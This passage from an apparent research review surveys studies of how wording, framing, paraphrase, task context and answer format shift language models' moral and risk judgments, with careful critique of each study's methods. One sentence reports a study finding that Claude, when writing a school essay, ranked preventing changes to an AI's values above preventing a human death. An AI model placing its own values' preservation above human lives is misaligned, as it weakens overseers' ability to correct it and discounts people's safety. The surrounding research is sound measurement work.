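Zhang and colleagues then checked whether noise or their particular templates could explain the results. They rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on three of the models. The risk shift was 0.363 points with both the original templates and the conversational versions. Two runs of the same conversational prompt gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, even at temperature 0, while a run of the gain wording and a run of the loss wording differed 34.3% of the time. Noise between runs therefore accounts for perhaps a fifth of the disagreement.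 The 7.1% comes from identical prompts, and an ordinary rewording that favours neither gains nor losses might well change more answers than that.

In the main experiment, the risk shift fell as the chance of success rose, from 0.535 points at 20% to 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. A model that added a fixed amount of caution whenever the prompt mentioned failure would not produce this pattern. It seems more likely that the models gave extra weight to whichever outcome the prompt mentioned, since the loss wording states an 80% chance of failure when the chance of success is 20%. That would be frame-dependent computation. Noisy keys could also explain the pattern, because a sentence about an 80% chance of failure resembles the warnings in training text more closely than one about a 20% chance does.

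Stating both probabilities in every prompt nearly eliminated the effect. Recommendations changed in 6.7% of cases, about the same as the noise between runs, and the risk shift fell to −0.010. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment by Kühberger in which people no longer showed a framing effect on the disease problem once the certain option mentioned both the 200 who would be saved and the 400 who would not. Instructing the models to work out the missing probability and rely on the numbers helped less, leaving changes in 22.8% of cases. Prompts that state both probabilities in a common format hardly differ in wording and no longer hint at what the speaker thinks, so every explanation of the effect predicts that it would fade. Its fading therefore doesn't show that the models had been failing to do the subtraction.

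### A famous problem and an edited one

The two versions of the disease problem are logically equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. Mandel argues that people naturally interpret it as at least 200, in which case it isn't equivalent to "400 people will die". McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because similar effects occur with sums of money, where nobody would interpret a sure gain as a minimum.

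On this problem, the loss wording changed Jev's probabilities considerably but rarely changed its choices. Imperatrice and colleagues also report Jev's confidence, which for two options is twice the higher probability minus one. Their figures imply that the probability of the certain option fell from about 95% under the gain wording to about 61% under the loss wording. Jev still usually chose the certain option because its probability stayed above 50% on average. It chose the gamble only 15 times out of 500, always when the gamble was listed first, so even these choices depended partly on order. In the edited problem, the loss wording instead raised the probability of the certain option from roughly 69% to 79%. In log-odds, the shift was about 2.5 towards the gamble in the famous problem and about 0.5 away from it in the edited one.

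If Jev computed its answers by treating losses as people do, the shift should have gone in the same direction in both. The fame of the original may explain why it didn't. Psychology papers and textbooks print the disease problem alongside the finding that people gamble when they read about deaths, so a model could have learned to associate the two. The loss wording would then lead the model to reproduce the human answer, and a human-like framing effect would be a sign of retrieval.

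Another of Jev's results makes this more plausible. Imperatrice and colleagues asked which is more probable, that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. The second can't be more probable than the first, though people often choose it. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original version of this well-known puzzle and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version. Across 30 further versions it was wrong 54% of the time, always failing on nine of them and never failing on eleven. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that these results don't prove Jev had memorised the original. There are results for only one edited version of the disease problem, and running that version a thousand times doesn't show what effect another edit would have.

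### Questions that suggest an answer

A question can also push a model towards an answer by naming it. In *Framing QA*, Kim and colleagues use cases with agreed answers, such as a customer who wants to know how to file a small claim against a national chain. The right category for this case is "courts". Some questions name it ("Is this a courts question?"), some name a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"), and each has a negated form such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" Half of the right answers are "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score 50%.

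Nine open models averaged between 52% and 61% on these yes/no questions. Kim and colleagues found that the models correctly answered every question naming either the correct category or one particular wrong one in only 1% to 8% of cases. No model answered all the yes/no questions about any case correctly. These figures exaggerate the inconsistency somewhat, because "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean either that the statement is wrong or that it is indeed not a courts question. When the models chose from four categories instead, they got every question about a case right 1% to 35% of the time, although there were also fewer questions to get right.

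Accuracy in the multiple-choice format also depended on the category named in the question. It was 70% to 90% when the question named the right category, 55% to 62% when it named none, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. These questions are not information equivalent in Sher and McKenzie's sense, since someone who asks whether a problem is a consumer matter presumably has a reason to think it is. The errors were also concentrated in particular cases. The named category may have more influence when the model's own classification is uncertain, as frame-dependent computation would predict for finely balanced cases. But some cases may be hard under any wording.

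*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi et al., 2026) compared four ways to reword a yes/no question: swapping in a synonym, swapping in an antonym, adding a phrase that seeks agreement, and strengthening that phrase. Many models answered "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms caused particular trouble.

Antonyms need the same care as "should" and "should not". Answering "no" both to "Is it right for Dana to tell?" and to "Is it wrong for Dana to tell?" can be consistent, because telling may be merely permissible. Answering "yes" to both is contradictory on any reading, so it is much better evidence that wording has affected the answer. Takayama and colleagues found that some of the tendencies they measured were already present in models that had only been pretrained on text, so the people who rate models' responses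 can't have introduced those tendencies. They also found that later training did not fully remove them.

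## The same facts in a different telling or task

Most rewordings that matter in practice are not logically equivalent. Two accounts of the same story can differ in emphasis, or one can be in the first person and the other in the third. A question can also come up on its own or during another task, such as drafting a news article. Logic alone can't settle whether the content is the same in these cases, so an experimenter has to have readers or another model compare the versions. The experimenter also needs to know how often the model being tested changes its answer when someone merely rephrases the question.

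### The paraphrase baseline

A flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's decision differs between two versions of a question. It is hard to interpret on its own. If changing a patient from a man to a woman flips 15% of a model's diagnoses, the model may be treating men and women differently, or any change to the text may flip about as many. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing such edits with a paraphrase baseline, which is how often the answer changes when the text is reworded with no intended frame and the fact under study stays the same.

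In one experiment from Yanjiang's *When an AI Changes Its Mind* (2026), swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer to 14.9% of 919 questions from US medical licensing exams, and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions. The same statistical problem arises with moral dilemmas, even though they, unlike exam questions, don't have right answers.

Yang and colleagues also reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of medical cases with edits to the patient's description and the style of the notes. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond the paraphrase baseline. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, about six would be significant by chance alone. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when a model had to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

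A baseline paraphrase needs to change as much text as the reframing does, since models change their answers more often when more of the text changes. Comparing a fully rewritten story with a one-word paraphrase would exaggerate the effect of the frame.

Equal flip rates can also hide a real effect. Suppose paraphrasing turns 7% of answers from "yes" to "no" and another 7% from "no" to "yes", while a gender swap turns 14% from "yes" to "no" and none the other way. Both edits flip 14% of answers, but only the swap changes the share of "yes" answers. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the full probabilities case by case, which detects effects far better than comparing flip rates. However, companies that sell access to models don't always reveal those probabilities.

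Averages can also make a model look steadier than it is. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) adds text unrelated to the task, such as a jumble of random words and code fragments in many languages, and finds that individual predictions change even when overall accuracy stays stable. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the added text makes it get ten of those wrong and ten others right, its accuracy is still 80% but a fifth of its answers have changed. A model's average verdict on moral dilemmas can likewise stay the same while its advice on particular dilemmas changes.

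The baseline for opinions varies a good deal between models. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 questions about policy, technology and work, each with five paraphrases, at temperature 0. In the three most consistent models, about 90% of answers matched the majority answer for their question. But a model that says "yes" to nearly everything would also look consistent, so they computed Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For example, a model that says "yes" 90% of the time would give the same answer to 82% of pairs of unrelated questions. If it gave the same answer to 88% of pairs of paraphrases, its kappa would be only 0.33. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

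A single reviewer approved these paraphrases, and some of them change the question. One original asks whether higher education should be free to students. One paraphrase asks whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible without financial burden, and another asks about public funding for all citizens. Someone could think free tuition fair but unwise, or support public funding that still leaves students with some fees. Paraphrases that change the question raise the baseline, so a real framing effect may look like noise.

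### Stories told through a value

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of frames with paraphrases. Its benchmark, FRAGILE, has three kinds of frame and 24,070 choices between two options: 1,156 moral dilemmas, 453 decisions about which patient to treat first, 6,725 US Supreme Court cases, and 15,736 conflicts between roles, such as between a judge's duty in court and a duty to someone else.

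In value-tinted narration, a model first picks the values that would make each option seem reasonable from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, such as security and self-direction. It then retells the story so that one of these values shapes what seems central, without naming the value or recommending an option. The temporal frame rewrites the options to stress either short-term or long-term consequences. The vividness frame rewrites an option as an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

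Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option each model chose, then built each frame around the option it had rejected. The retold story favoured the rejected option. The temporal frame described the rejected option in short-term wording and the model's original choice in long-term wording. The vividness frame made only the rejected option vivid. Each model answered every prompt ten times with a single token, and the majority answer counted as its decision. The researchers also presented each choice with its two options swapped, to reduce the influence of order.

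The paraphrase baseline uses texts translated into another language and back, which changes the wording but is meant to keep the meaning. The table gives average flip rates, with baseline rates in brackets.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
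| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid wording changed between 9% and 17% of decisions, no more than paraphrasing did. Without that baseline, the changes would look like an effect of vividness. Value-tinted narration flipped about twice as many decisions as paraphrasing. It both flipped the decision and moved the probabilities a long way in 35% of Mistral's cases and 36% of Qwen's, compared with 17% and 18% for paraphrases. The three kinds of frame had the same order of strength in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

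The temporal frame's effect varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. The frame flipped 79% of Llama's decisions about medical triage, against a baseline of 42%. On moral dilemmas, it flipped fewer of Llama's and Mistral's decisions than paraphrasing did. Triage is about urgency, so words like "immediately" may be evidence about the patient in a way they aren't in most moral dilemmas.

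Two features of the design probably widen the gap between frames and paraphrases. The frames all push against the model's original choice, while paraphrases don't push in any particular direction. If users' own framings favoured each option equally often, fewer of them would flip the decision. A retold story may also change more words than a back-translation does, in which case some of the extra flips come from the size of the edit.

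### When the flip appears inside the network

Hwang and colleagues also looked for where in the network a frame changes the decision. They used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. At each layer, they measured how much the frame had reduced the lead of the model's original choice, and compared cases where the decision flipped with cases where it didn't.

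The two groups looked alike through the early and middle layers and diverged sharply in the last few. With value-tinted narration, modest differences appeared from the middle layers onwards. Hwang and colleagues conclude that framing does not change the model's intermediate representation of the meaning and takes effect only as the model forms its answer.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. They sorted the cases by the final decision, so the two groups had to differ by the last layer, whatever happened in earlier layers. The logit lens also detects only a preference for one answer token over the other, so it could fail to detect that a middle layer represents the danger in a story as more serious if the model has not yet turned this into a preference for "A".

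Their attempt to reduce the flips suggests that the frame has an effect before the final layers, where the logit lens shows the split. They found the directions in which temporal and vivid wording moves a model's activations, and removed those directions about two-thirds of the way through the network. They also told the model to set aside urgency and emotional pull, and added a direction taken from its activations when it was describing its own values. Together, these steps reduced flips from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. Without the removal step, 45.6% of Llama's decisions flipped under the temporal frame, compared with 13.3% under the full method. The frame must therefore already have been present in Llama's activations at layer 22 of 32.

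Instructing the models to evaluate the options objectively raised the overall flip rate to between 51% and 53%. Two unrelated answers to a two-way choice would differ about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the choice altogether rather than strengthening the frame's effect.

### Whether the retold story is the same story

The content may have changed between versions of FRAGILE's leading example. The original case concerns "a post with harmful ideology", which becomes "a post unsafe for people" in one value-tinted version and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. Hwang and colleagues describe these as the same facts seen through different values.

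A moderator deciding whether to remove the post would disagree. The original calls the ideology harmful, which is the main reason to remove the post. The last version calls it contested, and an idea can be contested without being harmful, so the rewording removes that reason and adds one for leaving the post up. A model could look up "remove harmful posts" for the original and "allow open debate" for the last version, apply both rules correctly, and still flip its answer because the description of the post had changed.

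The models that wrote the frames were told to add no facts, and GPT-4.1 mini rated from 1 to 5 how well each version preserved the original facts. Versions that scored below 3 were redone. The average score was 4.44 for value-tinted narration, 4.95 for the temporal frame and 4.92 for vividness. Three researchers who rated a sample gave averages of 4.51, 4.72 and 4.76. But the rating instructions were to expect value-laden words and to penalise only new factual claims or missing core facts, so replacing "harmful" with "contested" would count as a change of emphasis.

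Even examples with perfect scores change details that a careful reader would weigh. In one moral dilemma, sacrificing a child would avert a disaster that might end civilisation. In the retold version, the sacrifice is "the one action" that will prevent the disaster, which rules out alternatives that the original left open, and the harm to the child's family is no longer mentioned. In an example of the temporal frame, a plan to meet a community's "immediate needs" becomes a plan to meet its "enduring needs".

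Value-tinted narration has the lowest ratings for preserving facts and the highest flip rates, which is consistent with changed content causing many of the flips. But most versions scored well, so changed content can't explain all the flips unless the ratings are badly wrong. The doubling of the flip rate is good evidence that these models respond to how someone characterises a situation. It is still unclear how often they change their verdict when the situation is the same.

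### Voice, forum and instructions

Changing who tells a story should be a milder edit. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested such changes on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the posts. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged them, either blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asking for more information. Each model judged every original post three times, and the study used its most common verdict as the reference.

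| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edits: cut a sentence, alter a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one | 7.5% |
| Persuasion: add a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First person, without Reddit's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Third person, about "the main person" | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 22.5% |
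| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise, because three runs on the same unedited post disagreed 8.3% of the time on average. That figure is too high an estimate of the noise, since three runs have more chances to disagree than two. If a model's verdict varies between two options, a new run will differ from the majority of three earlier runs only a third to two-thirds as often as those three disagree. The noise is therefore roughly 3% to 6%. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after surface edits, although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts, so the edits seem to have had some effect on it. DeepSeek changed 8.2% of its verdicts, which could be noise alone.

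The two changes of viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models treat narrative perspective as morally relevant, but the prompts changed in other ways too. The original posts came with the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while the rewritten ones came with different instructions and labels such as "At_Fault". These labels also have slightly different meanings, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault without necessarily being an asshole.

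The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version hardly changed the voice. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Yet such versions flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and moving to the third person flipped only six percentage points more. Most of the effect may therefore come from the labels, the instructions and the loss of Reddit's vocabulary.

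Reddit's vocabulary could affect the verdicts of a model that looks them up instead of working them out from the facts. The forum usually blames the other party, and a model trained on thousands of its threads may associate their style with that verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training, but this doesn't remove a general association between the forum's style and its usual verdict. When they rewrote the posts, verdicts shifted away from blaming one party and towards blaming everyone or no one. A model that weighed the facts could shift the same way if it treated "at fault" as a milder charge than Reddit's wording.

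Changing only the instructions and leaving the posts unedited also flipped more than a fifth of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude's, though the two prompts also differ slightly in wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the evaluation protocol matters more than anything about the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tested protocols on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The protocol sample therefore had a larger share of cases where the verdict flips easily, which were those where the model had blamed everyone or no one.

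Without any instructions, models often gave sympathetic advice instead of a verdict, and the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another model sorted these free-text responses into the five categories, but it agreed with human readers only about half the time, so some of the 55% flip rate is sorting error. The sorting model agreed well with human readers on the simpler question of whether a response blamed the narrator at all, so the drop in blame is more trustworthy than the flip rate.

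Written reasoning made the verdicts only slightly more consistent across the three sets of instructions. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for its standard model.

Edits were more likely to flip a model's verdict on posts where its repeated runs varied more. The predicted flip rate was roughly twice as high for posts with a good deal of variation as for posts with almost none. Frame-dependent computation would produce this pattern, but so would any other cause of a shift, because any influence on the probabilities flips more verdicts when they start near 50%.

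The persuasive additions are more informative because each is expected to push the verdict in a particular direction. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A model that just agreed with the user would have blamed the narrator less often. The models may have taken defensiveness as a sign of guilt, which is a reasonable inference from how people talk about their own conduct. If so, the added line changed the evidence as well as the wording.

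### Stable utilities and changing tasks

A model that survives paraphrasing may seem to have a settled preference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the most ambitious case for this. They gave models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or saving a child from terminal illness, and asked which they preferred. Each pair appeared ten times in each order. They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model favours an outcome, using this formula:

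P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. Utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92% of its preferences between other pairs.

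Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, renaming the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the models neither choose at random nor react mainly to phrasing.

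There are 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes, and training text can't contain a verdict on most of them. A model is therefore more likely to evaluate each outcome and compare the two evaluations than to look up the choice. The evaluations could already be in the weights, but the model would have to compute the comparison.

Many individual choices can also change even when the correlation is strong. Each utility summarises about 700 answers, so a rewording can reverse many close choices without changing the utility much. And because the outcomes range from trivial to very important, any version that ranks a child's life far above a mug will correlate well with the others.

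Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead of the phrasing. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, choices to make on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could use up to 768 tokens to reason before choosing, but versions that allowed only a single token showed the same broad pattern.

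In the first study by Trhlik and colleagues, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" or was more democratic. The researchers compared every pair of tasks for each model and trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). About 5% would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The paraphrase figure comes from only one model and three positive results, but the contrast with changing the task is large.

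The second study fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The overall rankings barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average across the models, 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two tasks. Many outcomes can therefore change rank even when the correlation is high, and this could also be true of the correlations that Mazeika and colleagues report.

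Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate at which models traded money for human lives varied by a factor of 1.89. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video blog, and for none in the other three tasks.

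The figure of 2.47, like Elkins and Chun's index, compares the highest of several estimates with the lowest, so noise alone would push it above 1. Five estimates that were each typically off by a factor of about 1.5 would spread about as widely. Each utility rests on 980 choices per task, so errors that large are unlikely for most outcomes. But the ratio becomes erratic when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which probably explains the most extreme pairs. The cutoff for the top 5% of pairs, averaged across the models, was a highest rate about 38 times the lowest. Trhlik and colleagues ran their paraphrase comparison on the country rankings, so it doesn't measure how much rewording alone would change exchange rates.

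Changing the task can also change the question the model is answering. A model writing a video blog script writes in the voice of the presenter, and may choose whatever the presenter's audience would enjoy. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. They argue that this distinction doesn't affect whether a safety test in one context carries over to another. The distinction does matter for deciding what is stored, because a model could have one fixed preference and not apply it when writing for someone else.

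A bare question, with no surrounding task, is also a context. Relative to their own averages, all five models favoured richer countries more in this context and poorer countries more in video blogs. Agreement across a hundred paraphrases of the bare question could not reveal this difference, because every paraphrase keeps the same context.

A preference that survives paraphrasing is known to be stable only under the kinds of change that someone has tested. A model might answer that Dana should tell the employer in response to twenty phrasings of a direct question, then argue for keeping the secret when a user wants help with a Reddit reply. It could have stored a separate verdict for each setting, or it could have worked out both answers from Dana's story and what it inferred the reader wanted.

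## Separating the judgment from the form of the answer

Even when two wordings have the same content, a different answer doesn't prove that the model's judgment changed. The model may favor a particular word, letter or position in a list regardless of the case. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a dilemma so that "no" meant the other option could reverse the advice.

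In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. A model with this yes–no bias answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?"

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the studies behind this finding. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people in the United States answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. Further studies compared logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and used everyday conflicts like those on r/AmItheAsshole. 404 Media reports that in the everyday conflicts, the difference between the "yes" and "no" wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8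 to 33.7 for the four models.

The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This preference is part of their judgment about what to do, unlike yes–no bias, but the two are easy to confuse because most questions ask whether to act, so "no" means doing nothing. Questions that ask whether to refrain from acting separate them. If the question is "Should Dana keep quiet?", a model that prefers inaction will tend to say "yes", while one biased towards the word "no" will tend to say "no".

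The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. A version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that training a model to behave well as a chatbot may introduce the biases. The comparison covers only one family of models, and Takayama and colleagues found that some other wording tendencies were already present before that stage of training. Still, the comparison suggests that the lean towards "no" need not come from what a model has learned about moral cases.

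### Why a yes/no question cannot show what moved

Suppose the prompt is "Do you approve of Dana telling the employer? Answer yes or no", and the model answers "yes". The model has favoured telling, affirmed what the question asked, used the word "yes" and picked the option printed first. Any of these could be the reason it gave that answer.

Changing "approve" to "oppose" separates the model's stance on Dana's case from the form of its answer, because a model that favours telling should now say "no". But affirming the question, using the word "yes" and picking the first option still go together. If the model says "no" both times, we can't tell whether it was avoiding the word "yes", avoiding the first option or declining to affirm anything.

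Questions with two labelled options have a similar problem. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about the models' moral judgments don't hold because the presentation of the options confounded the results.

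### Measuring the stance without a yes or no

Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates these influences in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered about 1.35 million prompts in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested. Each dilemma is a choice between breaking a moral rule for a better outcome and keeping the rule. The main results use 18 of the 20 dilemmas, because several Claude models often refused to answer the two about a vet.

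Huang began with ratings instead of two-way choices. The model rated how acceptable each course of action was, and the difference between the two ratings gave its stance, θ. If it rated telling the employer 8 out of 10 and keeping quiet 5 out of 10, θ would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. θ ranges from −1 to +1 and is 0 when the ratings are equal. Each stance is an average over 24 rating questions, which vary the range and direction of the rating scale, the course being rated, and whether the question asks what is "acceptable", what is "right" or what one "should" do.

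The ratings also depended on wording, but much less than the yes/no answers did. For a given dilemma, the typical spread between rating questions was 0.10 to 0.21, while each configuration's stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 units of the 2-unit scale. In the median configuration, chance variation between runs explained only about a tenth of the spread. Most of the rest came from switching between "acceptable", "right" and "should", and some of that may reflect the slight differences in meaning between these words. Scales with negative numbers, which improved politicians' ratings in the experiment that Schwarz and Bohner describe, moved the models' stances by 0.06 or less on average.

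### Crossing the question, the order and the labels

Huang then gave the models yes/no questions in pairs. Let p₊ be the probability that a model chooses the rule-breaking course when "yes" stands for it, as in "Do you approve?" Let p₋ be the probability that it chooses the same course when "no" stands for it, as in "Do you oppose?" Two numbers summarise the pair:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The sum z estimates the model's stance, and the difference b measures how much the answer depends on which question the model got. A model that always favours the rule-breaking course has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so z is 1 and b is 0. A model that always says "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z is 0 and b is −1. If a model supports telling the employer in 30% of its answers to the "approve" question and 90% of its answers to the "oppose" question, z is 0.2 and b is −0.6. This model leans slightly towards telling,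 but its strong tendency to answer "no" makes it look opposed under the first wording and firmly in favour under the second.

To separate the word from its position, Huang ran every pair with "yes or no" and again with "no or yes". The average of the two values of b is the pull of the word, and half the difference between them is the pull of the position. Because "yes" still always affirms the question, Huang then replaced the words with codes, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and also swapped the codes and their order. The verb, the code and the order each have two settings, which makes eight prompts per dilemma. Averaging over them measures how strongly a model tends to affirm a question regardless of the verb, code or position, a tendency Huang calls verdict attachment.

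The two most instructive models are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, both with reasoning turned off.

| Measure, from −1 to +1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| b when the prompt says "yes or no" | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Pull of the answer word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Pull of the printed position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, codes A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Verdict attachment, codes 1 and 2 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
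| Verdict attachment, codes + and − | +0.07 | +0.39 |

A b of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said "no" in about 95% of its answers, counting both questions equally. The pulls of word and position imply that it would still have said "no" about 74% of the time when the options were ordered "no or yes". Verdict attachment was small by comparison, so nearly all of the apparent change in judgment came from the form of the answer rather than the judgment itself. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because Sonnet 4.5 often gave no usable answer. Only 43% of its sets of four prompts had usable answers to all four, and the share of usable answers ranged from 56% to 98% depending on the verb and the order.

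Luna had no such lean in ordinary yes/no questions and would have passed an audit that only reversed the question. But when it answered with the codes A and B, it affirmed the question about 71% of the time. It should affirm only one of "approve" and "oppose", but at that rate it must have affirmed both in at least 42% of pairs.

Luna's tendency to affirm may come partly from the coded format. Some of Huang's other results count against the alternative explanation, that Luna always tends to affirm but a pull towards the word "no" cancels this out in ordinary yes/no questions. With the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" as codes, Luna showed almost no pull towards either word, and with "I do" and "I do not" it leaned towards "I do".

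Luna's verdict attachment also depends on the verbs in the question. In a further experiment, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with questions about opposite actions, such as "Do you tell the employer?" and "Do you keep quiet?" in Dana's case. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and its answers instead showed a pull of −0.29 towards "no". The same change made Sonnet 4.5 say "no" even more often. The figure of +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to one pair of verbs, not a fixed trait of the model.

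Written reasoning reduced some of these effects. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's b shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's b barely changed as Huang requested more reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. GPT-5.4 mini's b instead grew, from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will write any. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5% of its responses.

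The date of an experiment can also affect its results. In matched tests, Sonnet 4.6's preference for one printed position roughly halved between June and August 2026, although the model's identifier had not changed. Its yes–no contrast stayed at −0.273. An experimenter who tested one order in June and the other in August could mistake the shift in position preference for an effect of wording.

The argument from a changed answer holds only if the judgment itself changes between the two framings, which requires a shift in z or θ and not just a large b.

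### Letting the model answer in its own words

Another way to remove the effect of answer codes is to use none. Huang told the models to decide what they would do and to state a single course of action in their own words, without a yes, a no or a letter. Another model then read each response and recorded the course of action it stated.

Of 23,035 responses from 21 configurations, 97.5% committed clearly enough for judges from two different model families to assign a choice, even though the models could have hedged. The judges gave the same classification 99.3% of the time, and they agreed on the course chosen in all 22,471 cases where both found a commitment. Reversing the order in which a judge saw the two courses changed none of 2,257 pairs of classifications. In a blind check of 120 difficult responses, Huang mostly agreed with the judges about the choice, but less often about whether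 the response had made one.

Across dilemmas, the choices in these responses also correlated with the other two measures of stance, the graded ratings and z, at 0.87 each in the median configuration. Three different ways of asking therefore give similar rankings of the dilemmas, which is good evidence that the models have stances that don't depend on answer codes. But the correlations could be just as high if writing freely made a model somewhat more willing to break the rule in every dilemma, because a constant shift doesn't affect correlation.

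Agreement between judges shows that the responses were clear, but framing could still have affected them. A model could clearly recommend telling the employer when the story stresses the danger on the road, and just as clearly recommend keeping quiet when the story stresses the promise. Free text is useful in framing experiments because a shift that still appears in it can't come from a preference for "no" or for the letter B.

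### When an unchanged answer hides a bias

The influence of answer form was not equal across dilemmas. Models gave consistent answers to dilemmas where they had a strong stance, and their answers to the two questions split widely where the stance was close to a tie. Huang fitted this pattern with a formula:

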